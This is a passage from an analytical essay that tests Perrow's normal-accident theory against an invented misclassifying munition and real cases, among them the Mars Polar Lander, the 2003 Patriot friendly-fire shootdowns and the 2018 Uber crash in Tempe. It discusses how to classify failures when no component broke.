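The critic still has a point about who is confused. The interactions at Three Mile Island baffled operators while they were trying to control the plant. Nobody operates the layers of a classifier, and the engineers who are puzzled by them study them weeks later, without time pressure. Williams and Yampolskiy add that the difference between linear and complex is ultimately subjective, since a process that looks complex to a beginner can become linear with experience. If so, a network might be complex today and become less so as the methods for studying it improve, even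 if its weights stay the same.

### Whether an element that works can have failed

The other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that Perrow's definition of a system accident requires several failures, and no element failed in the farm truck example. The tube feature responded to tubes, and the addition was correct.

An analyst can call an element's output a failure only by knowing what the output should have been. This is easy when a system consists of several models with separate jobs. Williams and Yampolskiy describe Pandora, an image-captioning system by Nushi and colleagues with an object detector, a language model, and a third part that ranks possible captions. If the detector misses a dog, it has failed. Pandora can predict errors that build up from small mistakes in each of its three parts, a pattern very close to Perrow's. A single classifier has no such division of labour.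 Its engineers specify the final label, and training determines what each element responds to.

If an element fails when it pushes the score towards the wrong label, examining the element alone can't reveal the failure. The bare-ground feature adds 0.8 in favour of "launcher" whether the field contains a farmer's truck or a real launcher. By that standard it fails in the first case and succeeds in the second, although its output is the same. A technician, by contrast, can find that a valve is stuck whether or not an accident follows.

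By this standard, there would also be failures almost everywhere. An empty ploughed field seen from above correctly scores −0.6, although two of the three features push the score towards "launcher". A defender of the complex-system view may welcome this result, because the constant of −2.0 then acts like Perrow's buffers, outweighing misleading evidence until all three features occur together. The resemblance is real, but it depends on using "failure" for something that happens in a large share of correct answers.

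Perrow's own cases include things that worked properly. During the fire on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a trained crew opened a door and met a series of explosions. They shut it and gave up on that part of the ship because they believed the oil was still producing explosive gas. The heat had actually burst three small empty gas tanks, stored just inside the door until someone could exchange them for full ones. Perrow calls this a sensible place to keep them, and the tanks did what sealed tanks do in a fire, yet he treats the episode as a nonlinear interaction that misled the firefighters. His everyday example of a ruined morning likewise involves lending someone a key, which is not a malfunction.

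These cases show that working parts can contribute to a system accident, but not that a system accident can involve only working parts. The tanker had already torn its hull on a wreck that some of its charts showed in the wrong place.

The remaining option is to look for the failures in the weights. Design is one of Perrow's six sources of failure, and the weights of 0.8 on bare ground and 0.6 on the overhead view are arguably both design failures. These two cause harm only in combination with a load of pipes. This is the best version of the view, because it keeps Perrow's wording and doesn't require any element to have malfunctioned. But both weights came from one set of training pictures, which showed launchers on bare ground from above. An analyst could just as well count that as a single failure, and Perrow's definition needs more than one. Someone who thinks the network as a whole did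 what its makers built it to do would count none.

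## The case that nothing failed and a third category is needed

An analyst who counts no failures in the farm truck case cannot put the strike in either of Perrow's categories, since both require failures. The strike may not even count as an accident. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow defines an accident as a failure that damages more than one unit and disrupts the system's output. They object that, under this definition, hundreds of people could die without an accident as long as the system was undamaged. The course review's version of the definition includes harm to people, which avoids this objection, so the main problem is with the two categories.

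Engineers, philosophers, a sociologist and a standards organisation have all tried to describe harm or error that occurs without a broken part, with spacecraft, software, airliners and cars in mind. Their categories only partly overlap, and the farm truck fits some of them much better than others.

### Components that meet their requirements

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents in complex systems often happen when every component works. Her usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced a false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The programmers had been told that such a signal would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs, the software and the engines all met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how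 the legs and the software would affect each other.

Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, gives a similar example from a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. It did this when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. Because the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, an accident that more reliable parts would not have prevented.

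Leveson has changed her mind, or at least her wording, about whether Perrow's scheme covers accidents in which no component failed. In 2004 she called them system accidents and credited Perrow with the term. She defined system accidents as those that arise in the interactions among components, and put accidents with several component failures in a separate category, component failure accidents. By that definition, Three Mile Island, with its stuck valve and blocked pumps, might count as a component failure accident. In 2009 she and her colleagues criticised Perrow for assuming that accidents require failures. A passage from her book, quoted in *System safety* (2018), uses a separate term, "component interaction accidents". Her later reading fits Perrow better, since his definition mentions "multiple failures". But *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI and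 past disasters, still cites Perrow for the idea that correctly working components can produce a system failure.

The argument depends on a strict definition of failure. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, defines it as the inability of a system or component to perform its specified function for a specified time under specified conditions. She rejects "intended" in place of "specified" because it leaves open whose intention counts. If people work out the intention only after a loss, engineers could not have designed for it. She describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran into a mound at the end of the runway. The software blocked the reverse thrusters because the conditions it used to detect a landing were not met. The designers had added this protection to prevent reverse thrust in the air, and it worked as specified.

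The lander and the A320 resemble the farm truck more closely than the reactor does, because their sensors worked but their software produced a false conclusion about the world. In those two cases, people had written the rule that caused the error. Nobody wrote a rule that bare soil indicates a rocket launcher, so it is harder to say that the classifier met its requirements.

The two accidents also needed different remedies. A more reliable computer would have made the same mistake at the reactor, but a classifier that labeled loaded trucks correctly would have saved the farmer, even with no other change to the munition. That counts against treating the strike as an interaction between the network and the rest of the weapon.

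Leveson's category fits better if the components are the stages of the project. The photographers may have taken good pictures of launchers where launchers usually stand. The engineers lowered the penalty as far as they could, the testers measured the error rate on pictures from the same collection, and the army used the munition for its stated purpose. Everyone did their assigned job, but nobody was responsible for checking whether trucks would stand on bare soil. Kroll and colleagues' account supports this division. They warn that treating a large model as a single component seems to reduce interactions but hides "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion". The farm truck strike can then count as a component interaction accident, although the interactions happened months before the munition flew.

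### What a trained network is supposed to do

Whether a network that behaves as trained has failed depends on the standard that an analyst applies to it. At least four are possible:

| Standard of correct behaviour | Did the farm truck's label violate it? |
|---|---|
| The software carries out the arithmetic fixed by the weights | No |
| Training reaches a low average penalty on the training pictures | No |
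| The error rate stays below the maximum in the contract | Not by itself |
| Every vehicle gets the right label | Yes |

A network can meet the second standard because of the shortcut that causes the error. Suppose a real launcher in a training picture gets a score of 2 from its own shape, while the truck label gets 0.5 and the third label 0. The network gives the launcher a probability of 74 percent, and the penalty is 0.31. If bare soil adds 3 points to the launcher's score, the probability rises to 98 percent and the penalty falls to 0.02. Training therefore rewards the network for using the soil, which lowers the penalty by about 0.29 on each such picture.

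A picture of the farmer's truck would have had the opposite effect if the collection had included one. With the soil's 3 points, the correct label gets a probability of 9 percent and the penalty is 2.41. Without them, the probability is 60 percent and the penalty is 0.51. Using the soil therefore adds 1.90 to the penalty on this picture, about 6.6 times what it removes on one launcher picture. If the collection has seven or more such launchers for every such truck, relying on the soil lowers the total penalty. If it has no such trucks, nothing in the training discourages relying on the soil. The training procedure lowers the average penalty, as its designers intended.

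Kroll and colleagues describe a health-care model that met the standard its developers had set. It helped to decide which high-risk patients would receive extra care, and the developers used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill each patient was. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias, but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. A model like this can predict costs accurately and still fail, if its purpose is to find the sickest patients.

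Dobbe (2022) argues more generally, in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, that a training objective combines many risky situations in one number without stating any of them, and that a low value does not show that the system will stay out of a dangerous state. Dobbe, who applies Leveson's work to AI, also advises engineers to expect models to fail and to focus on safeguards for when they do. So even a follower of Leveson may find it natural to call the model's mistake a failure.

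The contract standard does not remove the failure either, because a wrong label is still a failure even if the network's error rate is within the limit. Similarly, a buyer of fuses may accept that one in 10,000 will not blow when it should, but that fuse has still failed.

Someone who thinks software is different can reply that the bad fuse differs from the other fuses in its batch, while every copy of the network would label the farmer's truck as a launcher. In *On Malfunctioning Software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) draw a similar distinction between a type, such as a model of hammer, and its tokens, the individual hammers. An artefact dysfunctions if it does not or cannot do what it is supposed to do, like a hammer with a broken handle. It misfunctions if it may do its job but also has unintended and unexpected effects. They conclude that software types may misfunction in a limited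 sense but cannot dysfunction.

Their distinction fits the farm truck awkwardly. The network still recognises launchers, and its attack on a load of pipes could be an unexpected side effect, which would make it a misfunction. But labelling civilian trucks is one of the classifier's three jobs, and here it did not do that job. That failure is the kind of malfunction that Floridi and his co-authors say software cannot have. Their view works best for a program whose design states what each step should do, since a wrong result then comes from the hardware or from the people who wrote the design. Nobody wrote the classifier's weights individually, so the only design anyone can compare them with is the purpose of the whole classifier.

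Avižienis and colleagues would call the wrong label a failure. Under Leveson's definition, it is a failure only if a specification requires the right label for trucks on bare soil. A munition's buyer is unlikely to write such a detailed specification, but is also unlikely to accept that the classifier is working properly when it labels a farm truck as a launcher. The functional standard seems better for judging a single error, because each of the other three either describes an average or cannot be violated by one wrong label.

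### Limits without faults in road vehicles

In practice, car makers have to decide which safety process covers a camera system that works as built but does not recognise what is in front of it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has divided the problem between two standards.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Some malfunctions are random hardware failures, such as a camera chip that burns out. Others are systematic, such as a programming error that appears whenever the same conditions return, until someone corrects the design. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, concerns the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in how engineers specified a function or in how well it performs. A triggering condition in the driving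 scene, such as low sun or an unusually shaped vehicle, turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 therefore covers an intact camera system that cannot distinguish a pale trailer from a pale sky.

The crash of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016 illustrates the second kind. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when a tractor-trailer crossed the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. As Dobbe reports, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". The board also criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. ISO 21448 did not exist yet, but in its terms the inability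 to identify crossing trucks was the functional insufficiency and the crossing truck was the triggering condition. Dobbe calls the vision system "faulty", although he quotes the finding that the control system was not designed to identify the truck.

The farm truck fits these terms almost exactly. The network's reliance on bare soil is the functional insufficiency, and a load of pipes on a ploughed field, seen from above, is the triggering condition. The terms also closely match those of Avižienis and colleagues, who would call the same weights a dormant fault and the same scene an activation pattern. The two accounts agree about what happened but differ on whether a weakness that was there from the start, and that no check against the specification would find, should count as a fault.

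That disagreement affects how engineers look for hazards. An engineer who looks for malfunctions compares the product with its specification and adds checks that detect departures from it. Such checks would not catch the farm truck's label. ISO 21448 instead groups scenes by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers try to reduce the known hazardous scenes by improving the function or restricting its use, and they look for unknown ones by testing. The truck on the field was an unknown hazardous scene until the strike. Now that it is known, the army could forbid attacks over farmland until the makers have retrained the network.

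The boundary between the standards is less clear for a trained network than for a camera. Suppose the makers had a written rule that the training data must include trucks on bare soil, and an employee left those pictures out by mistake. This looks like a development error, which ISO 26262 covers. If nobody had thought to write the rule, the same gap would look like a functional insufficiency. The two networks could have identical weights and hit the same truck. ISO wrote both standards for road vehicles, so they don't settle how a military should classify its weapons, but they show that engineers can use a category for hazards that arise without a fault. That category describes the cause of a hazard, though, and doesn't determine whether the resulting crash is a component failure accident or a system accident.

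### A well-founded belief that turns out to be false

Downer starts with an accident in which a part clearly broke. On April 28, 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands, lost an eighteen-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

Boeing's engineers designed the aluminium skin to tolerate a crack of up to 40 inches. They divided it into panels about ten inches square, with straps around each panel to redirect a crack so that the skin would flap open in one place and release the pressure safely. Engineers also believed that no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. On the Aloha aircraft, salt water had got between layers of the skin that were not properly bonded, and tiny cracks had formed around the rivets. Many of these cracks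 lay in a line, and they suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to contain.

Downer argues that this was a component failure accident in Perrow's terms, because a single major structural element failed from a known cause. But he disagrees with the assumption, which he finds in Perrow and most other writers on disasters, that careful engineers can in principle foresee every accident of that kind. The belief about how cracks grow rested on laboratory experiments and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft. It was reasonable, and it was wrong. Downer calls an accident caused by such a belief an epistemic accident. He thinks these accidents are as unpredictable and unavoidable as normal accidents, but that they differ from them in other respects:

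| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident | The farm truck's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is more likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems | Image networks are fairly new and fairly complex |
| Whether it happens again | Unlikely in the same form | Likely | Every copy repeats it on the same scene |
| Established engineering knowledge | Rarely challenged | Challenged | Little changes if engineers already know about shortcuts |
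| What engineers can learn | Little | A good deal | They can add pictures of loaded trucks on soil |

The farm truck error differs most clearly from a normal accident because it will recur. The classifier will give a similar truck the same label for as long as its weights stay the same. Downer explains that a normal accident comes from one of a vast number of improbable coincidences, so the same one is unlikely to happen again. Perrow had discussed repeated accidents involving a cargo-door latch on the DC-10 airliner among normal accidents, but Downer reclassifies them because the latch was a single point of failure. Recurrence does not show that the classifier's error is epistemic, however, because an ordinary design mistake also recurs until someone corrects it.

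Mislabeling the farm truck is an epistemic accident only if a well-founded belief caused it. Here the belief is that a network with a low error rate on test pictures will do about as well in the field. In the invented case, the makers had poor grounds for this belief, because looking through their own pictures would have revealed the shortcut, so the error is closer to ordinary carelessness. The belief would have been better founded if they had photographed both kinds of vehicle on many surfaces and tested the network over farmland. If a rare pattern of shadow and furrows had still caused the wrong label, the error would be closer to an epistemic accident.

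Even this second case might not surprise an expert. Downer remarks that engineers who work closely with metal fatigue are generally unsurprised by its "surprises". They know that their theories will sometimes be wrong, but not where. Engineers who train networks are in a similar position, and it is debatable whether a belief is well-founded if the people who hold it expect exceptions. Aloha 243 is also open to dispute on this point, since the safety board blamed the airline's "deficient" maintenance programme. The airline protested that the aircraft met all the relevant requirements.

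In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the argument to other technologies whose failure societies cannot tolerate, such as nuclear reactors. He argues that even the most rigorous assessments can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models have inherent limits. The idea is therefore relevant to networks with much better training data than the munition's, though in those cases it explains why an assessment was wrong, not what kind of mistake the network made.

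### Whether a bad design is a component failure

A defender of Perrow can answer that all these cases involved a failure, because design is one of his six sources of failure. The Mars lander's designers did not allow for the signal from the legs. The reactor's designers programmed the computer to hold the cooling water flow at whatever rate it had reached. The munition's makers produced weights that treated soil as evidence of a launcher. If bad design counts as a failure, then when every component met its requirements, the failure was in the requirements. Perrow's classification of the Fermi meltdown supports this reply, since poor design contributed to the meltdown.

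The reply still allows some cases to be system accidents. The lander had one obvious design failure, and any engineer could have predicted that it would crash if its engines stopped too early, so it belongs in the component category. The reactor would be a system accident in Perrow's sense if the low oil level counts as one failure and the instruction to freeze the controls as another, because these combined with the timing of the catalyst in a way nobody had anticipated. The farm truck belongs with the lander if the makers' choice of pictures counts as one design failure, because everyone knew that a wrong label could lead to a wrong strike.

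The reply leaves a gap, as Aloha 243 shows. Downer classes it as a component failure accident, but Perrow's definition of that category requires an anticipated sequence, and engineers had not anticipated that the small cracks would join up. If the fuselage counts as one failed part, the accident was a single failure with an unanticipated effect, which fits neither of Perrow's definitions. An analyst could count the faulty bonding, the corrosion and the cracks as separate failures and call it a system accident, but Downer explicitly rejects the idea that it was a confluence of trivial errors. The gap comes from Perrow's wording, since he defines component failure accidents by their sequence and system accidents by both the interaction and the number of failures.

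The reply is also empty if it can be made after any accident. Investigators can nearly always describe a different design that would have prevented the harm. If the absence of that design counts as a design failure, nearly every accident contains one, and "failure" adds almost nothing to "accident". Leveson's objection to inferring intentions after the fact applies here. Component failure accidents and system accidents would still be distinct, because the distinction also depends on whether anyone had anticipated the sequence, but finding a failure would no longer be evidence for either.

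A stricter rule would count a design failure only if the design fell short of what competent engineers could have achieved with the knowledge they had. By this rule, the lander's design failed, because the noise from the legs was known and expected. So did the farm truck's classifier, because anyone who looked at the training pictures could have seen the pattern. Both cases fit Perrow's scheme without a third category. A harder case is a network whose makers collected varied pictures, tested it where the army would use it, and still could not have found the one combination of light, soil and cargo that produced the wrong label. An analyst who uses the strict rule would find no design failure there, and could either count the wrong label itself as the failure or put the strike in a third category.

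## The case for classifying the whole accident, not the network's error

An analyst can also apply Perrow's categories to the whole accident instead of the network's error. On this view, mislabelling a truck is one failure, which may combine with others or lead nowhere. The accident occurs in the wider system, which includes the network, its sensors, other software, operators, procedures and surroundings. Perrow's wording favours this view, since both of his categories describe how failures are linked, which can't be seen in a single failure.

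The analyst then needs to know what failed and whether anyone had anticipated how each failure would lead to the next. Investigators have published enough to try this on two cases. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The Patriot errors involved no neural network, but that hardly matters on this view, because the analyst does not look inside the component that erred.

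### A Tornado taken for a missile

The Patriot is an air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In Iraq its main job was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors from the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The main ones are:

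| What went wrong | What followed | Had anyone foreseen the link? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's identification equipment did not reply to the battery's signal, probably because its power supply had failed | The Patriot's computer did not receive the reply that would have ruled out a missile | Yes. Procedures covered a failed unit, but the aircrew had to know that it had failed, and the cockpit probably gave no warning |
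| The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad | The descending aircraft fitted it | Yes. Operational tests had revealed the risk |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | The crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace | Partly. A radio relay through another battery replaced some of what was missing |
| The Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system | They fired, with about a minute to decide | Yes. A researcher had warned about misplaced trust in 1992 |

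Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment answers a coded radio signal so that friendly forces can recognise an aircraft. Scharre counts the IFF failure, the computer's misidentification and the operator's mistake as failures of three independent systems. The Ministry of Defence's account suggests that they were less independent. The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the IFF failure helped cause the misidentification that the equipment should have corrected. The operators then relied on the computer's classification. The inquiry concluded that the computer would not have classified the Tornado as a missile if the aircraft had replied to the encrypted signal.

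The late shipment of communications equipment cut the crew off from the wider air picture. The battery also never loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal, and the inquiry thought the late shipment might explain why the crew had trouble obtaining them. If so, this was a small common-mode failure, since one cause disabled two seemingly separate safeguards.

Many people knew about the weak points. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted IFF signal was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also acknowledged in a briefing that earlier tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational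 testing at the Pentagon, traced such problems to joint tests in the early 1990s.

Whether the Tornado shootdown was a component failure accident depends on what "anticipated" means, and the same difficulty arises with Three Mile Island. People knew about nearly every link, but the crew's training concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms, so it made no provision for the sequence. If lack of provision decides the classification, as it seems to for Perrow, any accident becomes a system accident once managers neglect known warnings thoroughly enough.

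Accounts of the shootdown also differ on how much weight the misidentification should carry. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automation was probably sufficient to cause the shootdown, though other systems might have prevented it. Both can be true, because a wrong classification can be enough to start a strike when nothing stops it and still be only one cause of the accident.

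### The order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the commanders apparently wanted a second look before any missile was launched. But the crews left the system in automatic mode, so it could still select a target and fire as soon as a launcher was ready.

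On April 2, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the crews should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once.

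The interceptor had its own seeker, which it switched on near the end of its flight. Hawley thinks that the seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and picked up a nearby US Navy F/A-18C. The interceptor killed the pilot. Scharre, who had corresponded with Hawley, still wrote that it was unclear to the Army's investigators why the seeker picked up the jet.

The accident is easier to place in Perrow's scheme if an analyst takes the links separately:

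- Interference led to the false track. Ding considers this fairly unpredictable and hard to discover while engineers were developing the system.
- The false track led to the order. This was the expected response to a ballistic missile, so the director acted as the system's designers would have wanted.
- The order led to the launch. Anyone who knew both settings could have worked this out, but the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.
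- The launch led to the loss of the F/A-18C. The designers gave the missile a seeker so that it could hit a target directly, and had presumably not planned for a launch at a target that did not exist.

The third link most closely resembles Perrow's own examples. The standby rule was less than two weeks old and was meant to prevent another mistaken launch. Combined with the automatic mode, it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The zirconium sheets in the Fermi reactor were also a precaution that caused harm, but the consequence of a blockage there was well known, while the director did not know what the order would do.

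An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the board assumed that what its members could see afterwards had been clear to the crew. Classifying the accident as an operator's failure or a system accident therefore affects who gets the blame.

Hawley calls both shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, yet his own evidence makes that harder to accept for the Tornado. In a 1992 paper on automation in air defence, he warned against relying on the automatic mode. When he showed the paper to the head of the Army's inquiry more than a decade later, one of the investigators told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF [Operation Iraqi Freedom]". He could not have predicted the standby rule, which did not exist until 2003, but he did predict that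 crews would trust the system too readily, which was one of the main links in the Tornado case.

Ding divides the accidents similarly. He finds that normal accident theory fits the F/A-18C accident best, and that operators and pilots already knew about most of the Patriot's other identification faults. The Patriot therefore seems to have been involved in one component failure accident and one system accident within eleven days, with some of the same weaknesses in both.

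### Two out of eleven engagements

Scharre reports that the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements during the invasion. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but in one of them the Patriot was the target. A US F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar with a missile after the radar had locked on to his aircraft.

The rate looks much lower when measured against the number of chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot units, and estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the units made two million observations, two shootdowns would be one mistake in a million. The units engaged nine enemy missiles in the same period. Friendly flights therefore outnumbered the missiles engaged by more than 4,000 to one, although the system was designed for heavy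 missile attacks.

Scharre argues that unlikely accidents are "normal" because even a very small probability leads to an accident after enough exposure. But exposure doesn't distinguish Perrow's component failure accidents from his system accidents. If an air force uses a million fuses and one in a million fails, it should expect about one failure, but that wouldn't be a system accident. Heavy exposure can explain why the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, but it doesn't show that the shootdowns were system accidents.

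### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, at 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, gives the labels that the software assigned to her and the path it predicted. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, summarises the last second and a half:

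| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
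| 1.2 | Bicycle | On a collision course |

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and from a goal assigned to its label. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of riding along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The sensors kept detecting Herzberg, and a person who marked her detected positions on a map would probably have seen a line leading across the road, but the software started over each time it relabelled her.

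This used up the time in which the car could have stopped. Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from those limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres at 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second. Herzberg was about 50 metres away when the software labelled her a bicycle moving along the next lane, 2.5 seconds before the impact, but only about 30 metres away when it first predicted that she was partly in the car's path.

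The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second. The engineers worried that false detections would make the car brake violently, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator during the pause, and an alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car still would not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

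The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. As with the farm truck, the investigators found a chain of decisions and limitations instead of a broken part. They are nevertheless easy to list as failures, and most of the links between them had been foreseen:

- *Changing labels.* Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes, which is why there was an operator in the car.
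- *Lost positions.* The engineers chose to drop an object's history when its label changed. They probably did not foresee what would happen if the label changed again and again, and they altered this part of the software after the crash.
- *Pedestrians outside crosswalks.* The software gave them no goal, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them and the operators met them regularly during testing.
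- *Delayed braking.* The engineers introduced the delay deliberately and relied on the operator to cover it.
- *No second system.* The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving.
- *An inattentive operator.* Long periods of watching a machine that works make people stop watching. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in October 2017, and had no automated way to check whether the remaining one was paying attention.

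In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of the system's functional limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly. Although the board did not apply Perrow's definitions, its wording suggests a component failure accident, with several failures in a sequence that the company had reason to expect.

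The link between changing labels and lost positions is the exception. Each rule is reasonable alone. A cyclist and a parked object behave differently, so a new label is a reason to make a new prediction. Together, the rules meant that the more often the software changed an object's label, the less it could use the positions it had already measured. Someone could defend calling the crash a system accident because of this link alone. But according to the NTSB, a watchful operator would have had time to brake, so the unforeseen interaction could lead to the crash only because a safeguard with a well-known weakness also failed.

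Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, emphasised the company's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). Macrae goes further. He analysed 48 reports on the crash and sorted its causes into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural ones. Uber had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager for its testing, and staff had no power to halt the tests if they saw a danger. An analyst can use Macrae's five groups without deciding which of Perrow's two kinds of accident the crash was.

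### Why Perrow kept the category narrow

The Tempe crash resembles the disasters that Perrow refused to call system accidents. Managers at Bhopal had let several safety devices fall out of use before the gas leak. The day before the Challenger launch, engineers warned that cold weather could affect the rubber seals in the rocket boosters, and their managers overruled them. The operators at Chernobyl had disabled safety systems to run a test. Perrow excluded these accidents because he considered them avoidable, even though the plants and vehicles were complicated and several things went wrong in each case.

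Perrow defines system accidents narrowly because of the remedy he proposes for them. In a passage that Scharre quotes, he agrees that organisations should try harder to reduce failures, but says that for some systems this won't be enough. People must then live with their risk, "shut them down, or radically redesign them". That conclusion only follows from accidents that could happen to a competent, careful organisation. If Bhopal counted as a system accident, a chemical company could excuse its negligence by calling the disaster unavoidable, and a critic could just as easily reply that the company should have maintained its equipment.

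Later writers often use "normal accident" more broadly. Scharre includes the Challenger and the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, and argues that the organisations behind such disasters were not "sloppy or lazy". He accepts that the Challenger had a discrete cause, faulty seals, but says nobody could anticipate every such failure. This is true of failures in general, but much less so of the Challenger's seals.

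Perrow's exclusions suggest a way to decide whether the Tornado shootdown was a system accident. He excuses people who missed a warning among thousands of reports, so a warning counts against that label only if a reasonable organisation could have picked it out and acted on it. The Army saw poor IFF performance in one exercise after another. By that standard, the Tornado shootdown and the Tempe crash belong with Bhopal and the Challenger, which Perrow does not classify as system accidents, while the F/A-18C shootdown remains a fairly good candidate for one.

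This standard depends heavily on judgements about competence. An investigator with a low opinion of an organisation will tend to find more warnings before its accidents, and so judge them more foreseeable, than one who thinks well of it.

### Hopkins on Three Mile Island

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in a 2001 article that Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures explain it well. The evidence appears in Perrow's own account, which includes the earlier incident at Davis-Besse and an engineer's written warning. On a management account, the people who ran American reactors needed a way to pass that information to the control room at Three Mile Island but did not have one.

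If that is right, the test gives no clear answer even for the accident that Perrow built it around. Perrow can repeat that warnings stand out only afterwards, but managers at Uber or in the US Army could say the same about theirs. It is hard to state a rule that accepts this excuse from one group and rejects it from the others. Such a rule would have to specify how many other reports must surround a warning before nobody can be blamed for missing it.

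Hopkins's objection is strongest against the view that analysts should classify the whole accident, because that view depends entirely on the test of anticipation. Someone who calls a network a component can at least point to the item the army bought, but someone who classifies accidents by their links has to establish what people knew, when they knew it and whether they could have acted, often from incomplete records. The Defense Science Board complained that investigators of the Patriot incidents often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

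Despite this objection, Perrow's terms help describe a difference that most people would recognise between the Tornado and F/A-18C cases, even if they don't settle every case. In the Tornado case, the crew and the computer misidentified an aircraft, and several known weaknesses kept anyone from correcting the error. In the F/A-18C case, a director gave an order that had an effect the director did not intend.

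### Software procurement as a rival explanation

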